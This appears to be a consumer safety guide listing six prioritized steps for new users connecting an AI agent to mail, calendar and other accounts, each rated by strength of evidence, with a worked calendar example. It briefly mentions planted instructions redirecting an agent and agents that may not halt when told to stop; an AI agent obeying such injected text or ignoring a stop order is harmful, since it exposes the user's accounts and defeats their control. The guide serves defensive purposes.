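A new user needs a list short enough to finish, with the most important items first. The first three items here take some time at the start but need little attention afterwards.

| What to do | Why | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Connect only the accounts the task needs, and start from the AI product's own settings | An agent can't leak or delete what it can't reach, and a link in an email may lead to a malicious app | Strong that limits block these harms, but nobody has measured how much harm they prevent for ordinary users |
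| 2. Turn off tools that send, delete, share or pay, unless the task needs them | A planted instruction or a mistake then has fewer ways to do damage | Strong, for the same reason, although a connector can gain new tools later |
| 3. Have banks and other important services send password resets to an address the agent can't read | Someone who controls the agent could otherwise take over those accounts | Sound reasoning, but no figures on how often this happens |
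| 4. Set the product to ask before payments, permanent deletions, public posts and messages to new people, and check each request against the original task | These actions are hard to undo, and the user knows what they asked for | Moderate, since people blocked 45% to 76% of harmful requests in one experiment but only 14% in another |
| 5. Find out how to stop the agent and revoke its access, and try both once | A typed order to stop may not work | Weak, based mostly on individual cases, but it takes only a few minutes |
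| 6. Set a reminder every three months to disconnect unused tools, and report anything suspicious when it happens | Connectors change, and one report can protect other users | Moderate for phishing, where reminders and staff reports both helped, but untested for connectors |

Suppose someone wants an assistant to find free times for meetings and draft replies to invitations. They connect their calendar and mail, and turn off every tool except those for reading and drafting. They move their bank's password resets to a second email address. Before using the assistant for real work, they start a harmless search, stop it, disconnect the calendar and connect it again. All this might take 20 minutes. After that they send the replies themselves, so they rarely need the fourth item until they decide to let the assistant send mail.

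Some products don't let users switch off individual tools. With those products, it is better to leave the mailbox unconnected and paste in the few messages the assistant needs, after removing anything private.

The list leaves out reading tool descriptions, inspecting code and watching for prompt injection. People with the right skills may still find these worthwhile, but most new users can't do them reliably, and each extra item makes users less likely to finish the rest. Someone who will do only one thing should turn off the tools that send, delete, share or pay.
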